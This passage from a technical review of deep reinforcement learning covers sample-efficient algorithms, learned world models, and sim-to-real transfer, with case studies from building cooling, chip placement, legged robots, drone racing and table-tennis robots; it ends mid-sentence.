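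Jerry Luo and colleagues described a clearer test in 2022, in which reinforcement learning agents controlled the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. The agents learned partly from the existing controllers' records, and saved about 9% and 13% of the energy in live trials. A controller that makes a decision every five minutes gathers only about 105,000 samples a year, fewer than an Atari agent gets in an hour of training on many copies of a game. The buildings also couldn't be reset or sped up, so this is the strongest of the physical cases against the premise. It also depended on a working controller that had already produced safe data, and on meters that measured energy use automatically.

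### The dispute over chip placement

Success is less certain in chip design. Designers must arrange a chip's large blocks, such as memory, so that the wires stay short and uncrowded. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a method in *Nature* that places the blocks one at a time and, once all are placed, receives a reward based on estimated wire length and crowding. They reported that it matched or beat human experts in under six hours. Li includes the method among Google's applications of reinforcement learning.

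Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues tested Google's public code in 2023 and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing generally produced better layouts than it did. Simulated annealing is an older method that makes random changes, keeps every improvement and also accepts some changes that make the result worse, though fewer as it goes on. Igor Markov, another critic, argued that the original paper left out important details and used weak comparisons.

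Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that Cheng and colleagues hadn't run the method as published. According to the reply, Cheng's team didn't first train the agent on other chips, used far less computing power and stopped training too early. Google says it has used the method in several generations of its TPUs. That is good evidence that the layouts are usable, but it doesn't settle whether the method beats the alternatives, because outsiders can't repeat a comparison on Google's private designs.

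Either way, chip placement doesn't test reinforcement learning in an unstructured environment, because the agent practises inside a computer, has a complete description of the chip and can start again instantly. The dispute shows that reinforcement learning may not be the best method even when all these conditions are met.

### Products and robots

Some companies use reinforcement learning on live customers. Li's examples include Microsoft's Personalizer, Meta's system for deciding when to send notifications and order dispatching at the ride-hailing company Didi. Li describes contextual bandits as mature and widely applicable. These methods choose an action for the current situation, such as which headline to show, but ignore its effect on later situations. The environment is real and customers' tastes are hidden, but a large website can easily make millions of attempts and see each result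 almost at once. Credit assignment is also easy because the problem has no long horizon.

Robots have a harder time. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, graded published systems by where their developers had tested them:

| Level | Where the system has worked |
|---|---|
| 0 | Simulation only |
| 1 | Limited laboratory conditions |
| 2 | Varied laboratory conditions |
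| 3 | Confined real-world conditions |
| 4 | Varied real-world conditions |
| 5 | Commercial products |

Four-legged walking has reached commercial products, and a learned policy has raced drones at champion level. The systems at levels 3 and 4 mostly trained in simulation and then ran on a robot without further training. This works best for walking and navigation, where the physics is fairly easy to simulate and designers can reward each bit of progress. It has also worked for some object handling, such as grasping and assembly, but less well for picking up and placing varied objects. In city driving, deep reinforcement learning was still limited to simulation or strictly confined cases. Successes were rarest in tasks such as working alongside people, because human behaviour is hard to simulate and practising with real people is unsafe.

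The grades are approximate because many papers describe only one real-world trial. The levels measure how thoroughly a system was tested, not how difficult its task was, so a robot that walks reliably over varied ground can get a higher grade than one that sometimes cooks a meal in a laboratory.

### Which conditions were necessary

Several features of the games were convenient but not essential. OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and the balloon controller all worked with incomplete information. None of the physical systems had self-play opponents or exact rules.

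Fixed conditions weren't essential either, though adapting to changes took extra work and computing power. Dota 2's developer updated the game while OpenAI Five was training, and the researchers modified the network more than 20 times so training could continue. They later trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game, using about a fifth of the computing power, and it won over 98% of its games against the original.

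An easy, low-risk way to practise comes much closer to being necessary. Most of these agents practised in a simulator, a copy of the game or a learned model, while the product systems had millions of customers to learn from. The commercial buildings had none of these, but they had records from a controller that already did the job. In the physical systems, developers avoided letting an untrained agent learn by failing on real equipment.

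All the agents also had a score that a computer could calculate. Designing the score was sometimes difficult, but nobody had to judge each attempt. The protein shells show that such a score can still be a poor substitute for the real goal.

A list of successes can't prove that any of these conditions is necessary, because researchers choose problems that suit their methods and rarely publish failures. Experiments that remove one form of help are better evidence. AlphaStar did badly without data from human games, and the simulated hand that Zhu and colleagues trained from camera images failed without resets. Berner and colleagues expected the approach that had worked for Dota 2 to extend to any continuous contest between two teams that a computer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies. OpenAI also acknowledged that collecting so much experience can be impractical outside games and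 simulations.

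## Reusing experience, larger networks and learned models

The game-playing agents used far more experience than a robot can collect. Researchers have tried to reduce the amount needed by training more often on each stored sample, using larger networks, and having the agent learn a model of its environment. All three methods use more computation so that the agent needs less data, which is worthwhile when computing is easier to get than robot time.

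### Why off-policy learning needs fewer samples

A stored sample remains accurate after the policy changes, as long as the environment stays the same. An off-policy critic can therefore keep learning from it by taking the stored next state, choosing an action there with the current policy, and bootstrapping from the value of that action. The basic policy gradient can't reuse the sample this way because it weights each action by a return that depends partly on what the old policy did afterwards. According to *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou et al., 2018), on-policy methods need new samples for nearly every update, and harder tasks need both more updates and more samples per update.

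The gap can be very large when data are limited. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) compares agents after 2.5 million decisions per Atari game. PPO scored 0.02, DQN 0.17 and Rainbow 0.61, where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score. These figures are interquartile means (IQMs), which average the middle half of the results so that a few extreme games don't dominate. PPO normally trains for much longer, so its score reflects its slow start rather than how well it can eventually play.

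Soft actor-critic (SAC), the off-policy method in several of the earlier experiments, maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big]$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, or randomness, of the policy, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how heavily it is weighted. Each update moves the policy towards choosing actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. Suppose two actions have estimated values of 10 and 9.9. The policy picks the better one 52% of the time with $\alpha = 1$, 73% with $\alpha = 0.1$, and almost always with $\alpha = 0.01$. SAC therefore keeps trying actions that look nearly as good as the best one and drops those that look clearly worse. The right temperature depends on the size of the rewards, so Haarnoja and colleagues added a rule that adjusts it automatically.

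Learning from fewer samples doesn't always make training faster. *Squint* (Almuzairee and Christensen, 2026) gave several methods 15 minutes to learn simulated robot-arm tasks from images. DrQ-v2, a method known for its sample efficiency, ran one copy of the simulator and never learned to lift a cube. A version of SAC that ran 1,024 copies and made only one update for every four samples lifted it 99.8% of the time. On a physical robot, samples are the scarce resource, so there is more reason to make many updates per sample.

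### When more updates make learning worse

SAC normally makes one update per sample. In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Xinyue Chen and colleagues (2021) raised this replay ratio on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Five or 10 updates per sample helped slightly, but 20 made performance much worse. The errors in the value estimates became unstable and varied widely between state–action pairs. Uneven errors can make a bad action look best, and repeated bootstrapping spreads these errors to other estimates before new samples can correct them.

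The researchers' remedy, REDQ, trains ten Q-networks that start from different random weights. For each update it picks two of them at random and uses the lower of their estimates in the target:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{i \in \mathcal{M}} Q_i(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s')\Big)$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the chosen pair, and all ten networks train towards the same target. The policy update uses the average of the ten, which reduces noise, while the size of $\mathcal{M}$ controls how pessimistic the target is. In the earlier example of 18 equally good actions with random errors, the highest estimate was about 1.8 too high on average. Using the lower of two estimates for each action makes the highest about 0.9 too high, and using the lowest of ten makes it about 0.6 too low. Too much pessimism also harmed learning in the experiments, and a pair worked best.

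The table shows how many samples each method needed to reach a given score on four simulated walking and hopping tasks.

| Task and score | SAC | REDQ | SAC ÷ REDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, 3,500 | 933,000 | 116,000 | 8.0 |
| Two-legged walker, 3,500 | 440,000 | 141,000 | 3.1 |
| Four-legged Ant, 5,000 | 771,000 | 153,000 | 5.0 |
| Humanoid, 5,000 | 945,000 | 255,000 | 3.7 |

At ten decisions a second, the humanoid's training would take about 7 hours with REDQ and 26 with SAC.

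REDQ's results also cast doubt on an argument for learned models. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), a 2019 method, was far more sample-efficient than SAC. It trained on a mixture of real experience and experience generated by its learned model, but it also made 20 to 40 updates per real sample. REDQ made 20 updates per real sample without a model, and its average score over the four tasks was 1.4 times MBPO's halfway through training and 1.1 times at the end. Much of MBPO's advantage over SAC may therefore have come from the extra updates.

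Those updates can take longer than collecting the data. In *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021) measured 2.3 seconds of processing per sample for REDQ on Ant, using an old graphics processor. At that speed, 153,000 samples would take about four days to process, although a robot could collect them in a little over four hours. Their method, DroQ, cuts this to about 0.95 seconds per sample by using two networks instead of ten. It uses layer normalisation and dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units each time it runs, so two networks can supply some of the variety of a larger ensemble. DroQ needed about as many samples as REDQ overall.

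### Resetting the network

Nikishin and colleagues found that a high replay ratio can also leave a network unable to learn from new data. BBF, the agent in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, makes eight updates per decision, 32 times as many as DQN. To prevent this problem, every 40,000 updates it resets its final layers to random weights and moves the weights of its earlier, image-processing layers halfway towards random values, while keeping its replay buffer.

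Over the first 10,000 updates after each reset, BBF gradually reduces the number of reward steps it adds up before bootstrapping from ten to three. Longer sums spread reward information faster but leave larger errors in the end. Over the same period, BBF raises the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997, which extends the effective horizon from about 33 decisions to 333. This schedule outperformed fixed settings.

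BBF also learns more from each sample by learning to predict its own internal description of future screens. A reward is a single number, often 0, but this description contains many numbers that the network can learn from. Removing this task reduced scores substantially. BBF is usually classed as model-free because it doesn't plan or practise with its predictions, but it does learn something about how the game works.

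### Why larger networks used to fail

Most deep reinforcement learning used small networks long after other fields had moved to large ones. The agent that BBF is based on got worse when researchers widened its network. BBF could use a network four times as wide, but only with resets, weight penalties and a target network.

Widening BBF further without new safeguards makes it worse again. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) increased it from 39 million to about 210 million parameters, and its Atari 100k IQM fell from 0.84 to 0.72. They then trained five separate networks of the original size, with a similar total number of parameters, gave each its own replay buffer, and averaged their value estimates. This ensemble scored 0.96 and used about eight times the original's computing time, compared with 14 times for the single large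 network. The improvement was modest, and the ensemble beat the original on only 15 of 26 games, with five runs per game. All three agents made two updates per decision to save computation, so their scores are lower than BBF's best.

The failures probably occur because bootstrapped targets are partly wrong and keep changing, and a large network can fit their errors more closely. In 2024, Michal Nauman and colleagues showed in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* that a larger critic can help if its design controls this overfitting. Their method, BRO, combined a critic of about 5 million parameters, several times the usual size, with layer normalisation, weight penalties and resets. It learned difficult simulated tasks, such as making a dog-like robot run, within a million steps. The researchers also found that enlarging the critic was often a better use of computation than increasing the replay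 ratio.

SimBa, which Hojoon Lee and colleagues introduced the same year, changes only the network. It rescales the observations and normalises the final features, and each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. This design makes it easier for a large network to start with a simple function and add detail as needed. SimBa's successor, SimbaV2, averaged 840 out of 1,000 on a standard set of control tasks after a million steps, compared with 780 for TD-MPC2, a leading method that plans with a learned model (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026, *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

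In 2025, Kevin Wang and colleagues trained networks with up to 1,024 layers, compared with the usual two to five. They used contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a network to distinguish future states that followed a given state and action from states that came from other attempts. This avoids bootstrapping, so the network isn't trained on its own errors. On most of their goal-reaching tasks, deeper networks performed at least twice as well as shallow ones, and some learned new behaviour, such as making a simulated humanoid vault over a maze wall. But the agents trained in many copies of a fast simulator, so the results are evidence that depth can help when data are plentiful, but don't show that a physical robot could learn this way.

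### How much computation saves how much data

If more computation can replace some data, a developer needs to know the exchange rate. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025), by Oleh Rybkin and colleagues, estimates it by fitting curves to small training runs. For a given task and target score, the number of samples needed at replay ratio $\sigma$ is approximately

$$D(\sigma) = D_{\min} + \left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)^{a}$$

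$D_{\min}$ is a minimum that extra training cannot remove, while $a$ and $b$ describe how quickly extra updates help. Suppose $D_{\min}$ is 100,000, $a$ is 0.5, and the second term is 400,000 at one update per sample.

| Updates per sample | Samples needed | Total updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 0.5 million |
| 4 | 300,000 | 1.2 million |
| 16 | 200,000 | 3.2 million |

Going from 1 to 4 updates per sample saves 200,000 samples but requires 700,000 extra updates. Going from 4 to 16 saves only another 100,000 samples and requires 2 million more updates. For a robot making ten decisions a second, the second saving is less than three hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of the computer and the robot, which the formula can be used to compare before a long run.

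*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025), by Preston Fu and colleagues, adds network size to the analysis. A small network with many updates can need the same amount of data as a larger one with fewer updates, but one combination uses the least computation. That combination follows a power law in the amount of data. Increasing only the replay ratio or only the network size required substantially more data than balancing the two. The constants have to be fitted for each task using small trial runs. The researchers worked in simulation, where such runs are easy to do, but a developer with a single robot may not be able to do enough of them.

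### Planning with a learned model

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, plans much as AlphaGo Zero does but without knowing the rules. It has to learn the consequences of its actions, and it does this with three connected networks. Before each move, it works as follows:

1. The first network turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers that describes the present situation.
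2. The second network takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the future return.
3. The third network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
4. The search uses the third network to follow a sequence of actions until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined. It evaluates that situation with the second network and updates the estimates for the actions that led there.
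5. After repeating this, 50 times per decision in the original Atari experiments, the agent chooses among actions according to how often the search tried them.

During training, MuZero feeds the actions from a recorded sequence through its model for five steps. It adjusts all three networks so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the values match later returns and the action probabilities match the search's choices. The hidden state doesn't have to reproduce the screen, so it can leave out a moving background, for example, if the background doesn't affect the reward or the best action.

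That freedom becomes a weakness when data are scarce, because rewards and values alone provide little information about how a game works. EfficientZero, the agent in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, adds a training signal much like BBF's, which trains the predicted hidden state to match the one the network computes from the real next screen. It also predicts the total reward over several steps, which is easier than predicting the exact frame on which a point arrives. For older data, it relies less on recorded rewards and recomputes more of the target with a fresh search, since the old policy's later actions may no longer be relevant.

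### Practising inside the model

Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains on experience simulated by its model instead of using the model to search before every move. The model compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also learns to reconstruct the image from the code, which provides a training signal even when there is no reward.

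To train its policy, Dreamer picks a situation from its replay buffer and runs the policy inside the model for about 15 steps, using codes instead of images. The critic estimates the return from the last imagined state onwards. Dreamer then updates the policy and critic from the imagined rewards and values, and it keeps improving the model with new experience from the real environment. The trained policy can act immediately because it doesn't have to search.

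In 2023, DreamerV3, which learned from images, became the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. To reach a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, find iron and dig deep underground, which takes many thousands of steps. The agent earned a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way, and the researchers made blocks break faster than in the normal game. DreamerV3 found its first diamond only after about 30 million steps, or 17 days of play, which is more experience than most robots could collect.

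Dreamer 4 (2025) learned the same task without playing the game. Hafner and colleagues trained its model on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, taught a policy to imitate the players, and improved that policy by practising inside the model. The resulting policy obtained a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long test games and an iron pickaxe, a necessary earlier step, in 29%. In a separate test, the model learned most of the effects of players' actions when only 100 hours of the video included a record of those actions. This matters for robots because ordinary video is plentiful but rarely shows which motor commands produced a movement.

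The most direct test outside simulation is DayDreamer, which Philipp Wu and colleagues published in 2022. They put a four-legged robot on its back and gave it rewards for turning over, standing and walking forwards. It learned all three in about an hour, with no simulator and no demonstrations. After about ten more minutes of training, it could withstand pushes or roll back onto its feet. A robot trained with SAC for the same time learned to turn over but not to stand or walk. People still had to move the robot when it reached the edge of the room. Its reward was calculated from its own sensors, which would be much harder to do for a household chore.

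### Which approach scores best on two hours of Atari

The table shows interquartile mean (IQM) scores on the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows two hours of play per game. EfficientZero's score comes from *MINT* (2026), and Bozhou Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the others in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*.

| Agent | How it uses a model | IQM |
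|---|---|---|
| DrQ (2020) | No model | 0.28 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Practises inside it | 0.49 |
| IRIS (2022) | Practises inside it | 0.50 |
| DIAMOND (2024) | Practises inside it | 0.64 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Plans with it | 1.02 |
| BBF (2023) | Predicts future descriptions, but doesn't plan | 1.05 |
| Bozhou Chen and colleagues (2026) | No model | 1.07 |

The new method in the last row targets a feedback loop in Q-learning. When an action earns a reward, the network tends to raise that action's value in the next state too, because the two screens look alike. The target then often uses the value of repeating the action, which raises the estimate again. With a discount factor of 0.99, a single reward of 1 could push the estimate towards 100. The method breaks the loop by excluding from the target any action that has just earned a reward. This rule can be wrong when repeating the action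 is best, but the agent did well when the rule was combined with an ensemble and resets of any layer in which a few weights had grown unusually large.

Its lead is too small to establish a new record, because the same agent's score can vary by more than that between reports. *NASDAQ* (2026), for example, lists DreamerV3 at 0.54 instead of 0.49. EfficientZero, which Bozhou Chen and colleagues left out of their comparison, has a higher median score than their method (1.12 versus 1.05), and BBF has a higher mean. Their agent exceeded the human score on 14 of the 26 games, so people can still do better on many games when an agent's IQM is above 1.

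BBF matches EfficientZero's score without planning, so planning isn't necessary for a high score. BBF also uses much less computation, taking 10 hours on half a graphics processor, while EfficientZero takes about 8.5 hours on four, plus hundreds of processor cores. Practising in a model can still work well, despite DreamerV3's low position. With 25 times as much data, on a larger set of games, DreamerV3 scored 1.46, more than twice Rainbow's score.

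### When the model is wrong

A learned model's errors compound because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If a model has a 95% chance of predicting each step well enough, it has a 46% chance of getting 15 steps right in a row and a 0.6% chance of getting 100 right. Training a policy inside the model makes the problem worse because it rewards whatever actions the model predicts will earn the most, even when the prediction is wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that a glass will survive a very hard squeeze, a robot may learn to squeeze that hard. An agent that keeps interacting with the world can discover the mistake, perhaps by breaking a glass, and correct its model, but an agent that learns only from recordings cannot.

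Model-based methods usually keep imagined sequences short to limit errors in the predicted states. MBPO starts them from real states in its replay buffer and runs them for 1 to 25 steps, depending on the task and the stage of training. Dreamer stops after about 15 steps and uses the critic to estimate the return beyond that point. Shorter sequences make the agent depend more on its value estimates, which have the bootstrapping problems described earlier.

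Another approach is to estimate when the model is likely to be wrong. The predictions of several networks trained on the same data tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. Some offline methods subtract a penalty from the imagined reward where the predictions differ, which steers the policy away from those situations. This fails if all the networks make the same mistake, for example because none of the recordings shows a glass breaking.

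Chang and colleagues argue that researchers have blamed too many problems on model errors. Their simplest example is a combination lock with ten possible actions at each step and a perfect model. If the agent imagines 1,000 random three-step sequences, it has a 63% chance of finding one that doesn't fail. With ten-step sequences, the chance is about one in 10 million. A better model can't help, because the number of possible sequences grows tenfold with each step. In practice, planners such as MuZero use a learned policy to choose promising sequences, but the difficulty returns when that policy is poor.

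The researchers then tested planning in two similar agents. TD-MPC2 normally plans three steps ahead with its model, while MR.Q learns a model only to improve its internal descriptions. The two models were about equally accurate. Planning improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of 17 simulated control tasks, but adding the same procedure to MR.Q made it worse on 16. On the task of making a humanoid stand up, MR.Q's score fell by 757 points out of a possible 1,000.

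The cause seems to be overestimation. The search selects the agent's actions, but the value function is trained as if the simpler policy network will select the next one. The value function therefore has to evaluate actions for which it has little suitable data, and some of its estimates are far too high. The search then favors those overestimated actions. Computing every training target with search would remove the mismatch, but it would require at least 256 times as many searches.

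Chang and colleagues instead trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate in both training and the search. The table shows average scores after a million steps. The first column uses a different scale from the others.

| Agent | Gym tasks | DeepMind control tasks | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
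| Search with the lowest of ten estimates | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

With only two value functions, the score on humanoid tasks with hands dropped by 0.40, which more than cancelled the gain. The same change also helped TD-MPC2 on average in all four groups.

These experiments show that a more accurate model may not help an agent whose value estimates are wrong. Short imagined sequences therefore don't avoid the instability of deep Q-learning, because the agent must still estimate the value of everything that happens after the sequence ends. The experiments don't show that model errors are harmless. All the tasks were simulated, and the agents planned only three steps ahead, partly because longer predictions become unreliable.

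## Training in simulation and transferring to the real world

Reusing experience and learning a model reduce the number of samples an agent needs, while simulation makes samples faster to collect. One robot making ten decisions a second collects 36,000 samples an hour. A computer simulating 4,096 copies of that robot at the same speed collects 147 million, and many simulators run faster than real time. A simulator also provides the state, rewards and resets that unstructured environments lack, and failures in simulation do no harm. If engineers change the robot's sensors or software, they can regenerate the data, whereas recordings from a physical robot may be out of date.

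Training in simulation shifts the difficulty to the differences between the simulator and the real world, called the sim-to-real gap. Real motors respond late, floors vary and cameras produce noise. As with a learned model, the policy may also rely on the simulator's mistakes, such as an unrealistic bounce or grip.

### Narrowing the gap

One approach is system identification, which means measuring the real machine and fitting the simulator to the measurements. Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues did this for Ace, a robot arm built by Sony AI (*Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, 2026). They recorded how each joint moved in response to commands and fitted a simple equation with a delay to the recordings. They fitted a model of the ball's bounce off the racket to data from games, then trained a small network to correct some of the remaining error. They also designed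 the robot to be easy to simulate, with joints that follow commands less than 5 milliseconds late. Where the physics is harder to write down, as with artificial muscles, a network can replace the equations, as in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026).

Measurements are never exact, so developers usually add domain randomisation. They vary the simulator's properties during training and look for a policy that does well across all the variations:

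$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim p(e)}\big[J(\pi, e)\big]$$

Here $e$ is a list of properties such as mass, friction and lighting, $p(e)$ is the distribution the developer chooses for them, and $J(\pi,e)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that version of the simulator. According to Stanford's course notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a range that is too narrow may leave out the real world, and one that is too broad can make the policy overcautious or require it to solve incompatible problems. Suppose one cup slips unless the robot squeezes with at least 12 newtons, and another breaks at 10. No single force works for both, so the policy has to find out which cup it is holding.

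A policy with memory can do that by tracking how the cup responds. Learning this from reward alone is slow, so teacher–student training splits the job in two. Reinforcement learning first trains a teacher that receives the full simulated state, including the friction and the exact shape of the ground. A student then learns to choose the teacher's actions from a history of the sensor readings the real robot will have. The student's training is supervised, so it gets the teacher's action as a target at every step instead of a reward.

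The weakness of teacher-student training is that the teacher may act on information the student doesn't have. For example, a teacher that can see through a cupboard door reaches straight for the cup, but the student has to open the door and look. An alternative, used for Ace, is to give the full state only to the critic, as in AlphaStar, and train the policy on realistic observations from the start.

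### A hand, walking robots and a drone

OpenAI's robot hand, which learned to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019, is the best-known case of large-scale randomisation. An ordinary algorithm computed which faces to turn, and the policy learned the finger movements with PPO. Training started with a single version of the simulator. Whenever the policy did well at the edge of a simulated property's range, such as the largest cube size, the training program widened that range.

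The hand practised for about 13,000 simulated years. In ten real attempts at each level, it solved 60% of cubes that needed 15 turns and 20% of the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. Including the flips between turns, the hardest scrambles took 43 moves. If all moves were equally difficult, a 20% success rate would mean that the hand had about a 96% chance of completing each one, and that these small risks of failure added up over a long task. The hand also relied on sensors inside the cube that measured how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, it solved 20% of the easier scrambles and none of the hardest.

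Learning to walk took far less practice. In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues at ETH Zürich used teacher–student training for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The student controller had no camera and sensed the ground through the robot's joints and movements. It was trained only on rigid simulated ground, yet the real robot walked through mud, snow, loose rubble and running water. Two years later, a version that combined these joint and movement readings with a map of the terrain hiked up a Swiss mountain path. It climbed 120 metres in 31 minutes without falling, four minutes faster than the estimate for human hikers.

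In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues showed how quickly such training can run by simulating thousands of ANYmal robots at once on a single graphics processor. The policy learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about 20, and it then worked on the real robot. Humanoids have since been trained in simulation too. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reports in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026) that the company Figure said its humanoid learned to walk from years of simulated practice collected in a few hours, and that the policy ran on the real robot without changes.

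Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, had a harder test because it competed against people. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues trained it for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. They then flew the real drone, measured how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulator's, added those errors to the simulator and trained the policy further. In 2023 they reported that Swift had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots and set the fastest time. But the gates were fixed, and Dürr and colleagues point out that the opponents had little effect on the drone's task.

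### Table tennis

In table tennis, the robot has to respond to whatever shot its opponent plays. The ball can travel at over 20 metres a second, and the time between shots is often less than half a second. Ace's policy, trained with SAC, sets a target position and speed for each of the robot's eight joints every 32 milliseconds. A separate planner turns these targets into a smooth movement. If that movement would lead to a collision, the robot instead follows a path that the planner has already checked.

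The developers trained the policy one shot at a time, entirely in simulation. Its reward depended on whether the ball went back over the net, where it landed and how it was spinning. It couldn't depend on winning the point, because nobody had a good enough model of how people play. For serves, they used a different search method and had expert players choose the best results on the real robot.

In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite amateurs and lost both matches against professionals. It won points mainly by returning the ball consistently, not by hitting harder. It also coped with events that are hard to simulate. The robot began changing its swing 49 milliseconds after one ball clipped the net, and it returned the ball.

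By April 2026, Ace had beaten seven of the eight professionals it played that year, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Those it beat included Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world rankings. Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires, and every opponent started with no experience of playing the robot. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist who lost to Ace, guessed that it would rank in the top ten among women and about 50th among men.

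Data from real matches contributed a great deal to this improvement, though the policy still practised only in simulation. The developers added professionals' shots to the training distribution and used match data to correct the simulated flight and bounce of the ball. They also made the critic about eight times larger and installed stronger motors, so the results don't show how much each change helped.

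Ace is strong evidence that learned policies can handle fast, unpredictable opponents, but its environment is highly structured. The table, ball and rules never change. Nine cameras around the court locate the ball, and three more tracking systems measure its spin from the printed logo.

Humanoid players are less advanced. *HITTER* (2025) describes a humanoid that returned up to 106 consecutive shots in a rally with a person, but it can't serve, so a person has to start each rally. *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026) reports full-court tennis rallies of up to 25 shots between two humanoids in simulation.

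### Why walking transferred before handling objects

Simulating a walking robot mostly requires an accurate model of its own body, which engineers can build once and reuse everywhere. Simulating a robot that handles objects also requires a model of each object. The robot's fingers touch only small patches of the surface, so a slight error in the modeled friction or shape can determine whether the object slips. Towels, cables and food change shape as the robot moves them, which takes much more computation to simulate. Mistakes in handling objects are also harder to recover from, since dropping a glass ends the attempt, while a walking robot can often correct a misstep with its next step.

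Walking and manipulation also rely on different sensors. Joint angles and accelerations look much the same in a simulator and on a robot, so ANYmal could cross difficult ground without a camera. Finding a cup on a crowded worktop takes vision, so the simulator has to reproduce lighting, reflections and clutter. Kitchens also vary in more ways than floors do. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Paxton (2026) attributes the weaker results in manipulation to the difficulty of simulating tasks accurately, and presents learned models as one possible remedy.

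Simple handling tasks now transfer well. Almuzairee and Christensen trained a small tabletop arm in simulation for 15 minutes on each of eight tasks, such as stacking a cube on a can. The arm's only inputs were a 16 × 16 pixel image from a camera on its wrist and its joint positions. The coarse image hides much of the visual difference between simulator and reality, and the researchers also randomised the lighting, colours, camera angle, friction and object sizes. The real arm succeeded in 73 of 80 attempts.

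A student trained to copy a teacher that saw the exact positions succeeded in only 53. The comparison counted the time needed to train the teacher, so a longer run might have narrowed the difference. All the objects were rigid and started close to the gripper, so the test left out most of what makes a kitchen difficult for a robot.

### Which algorithm to use in a simulator

When samples are easy to generate, the most sample-efficient algorithm may not be the best choice. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, SAC and the planning method TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer samples, but PPO often reached a good policy in less time.

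However, PPO had 2,048 copies of the simulator, while the other two methods had one each. Almuzairee and Christensen's results suggest that the copies matter more than the algorithm. With many copies, a version of SAC learned to place a cube in a container 99% of the time in simulation, compared with 29% for PPO.

Hamed and colleagues also tested whether domain randomisation helps one kind of algorithm more than others. They trained each algorithm without randomisation and with four increasingly wide ranges. The narrowest varied body mass by up to 15% either way, and the widest varied it from 0.5 to 1.8 times normal. They tested the resulting policies in 15 simulated environments close to normal and 15 further from it.

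All three methods could benefit, and none had a consistent advantage. Wider ranges often failed to help, even when they covered the test conditions and the narrower ones didn't. On a task of spinning an object with a finger, the narrowest range worked well in environments entirely outside it. A wide range makes the problem harder to learn and leaves less practice for each condition, which can cancel the benefit of covering more conditions. The study transferred policies only between simulators and tested the best of six training runs, so it shows little about how reliably a policy would work on a robot.

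### Learning on the robot after transfer

When a policy trained in simulation almost works on a real robot, a natural next step is to continue training it there. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala et al., 2026) studied this approach in more than 100 training runs on three robots: an arm that lifted a cube using camera images, a four-legged Unitree Go1, and a small race car that had to park quickly. After training in simulation alone, the arm found the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car overshot its parking spot.

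Simply continuing to train with SAC often made the policies worse. The critic had learned its values in the simulator, so some of them were too high for the real world. In what the researchers call a downward spiral, the policy moved towards the overvalued actions, which took the robot into less familiar situations, where the critic was even less accurate.

They found that changes to standard training could prevent it:

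- *Keep old data.* Training starts with an equal mix of stored and new samples, then gradually shifts to new ones. The stored samples keep the critic's training data from changing abruptly.
- *Collect before learning.* If the old data aren't available, the robot first runs the simulated policy unchanged to fill the replay buffer. The walking robot collected 5,000 samples this way and the car 1,250.
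- *Update the policy slowly.* The critic makes 20 updates for each policy update, and the policy also takes smaller steps.

A simplified analysis explains the last change. If each critic update multiplies the critic's error by $q$, the error that reaches the policy after $M$ updates is proportional to

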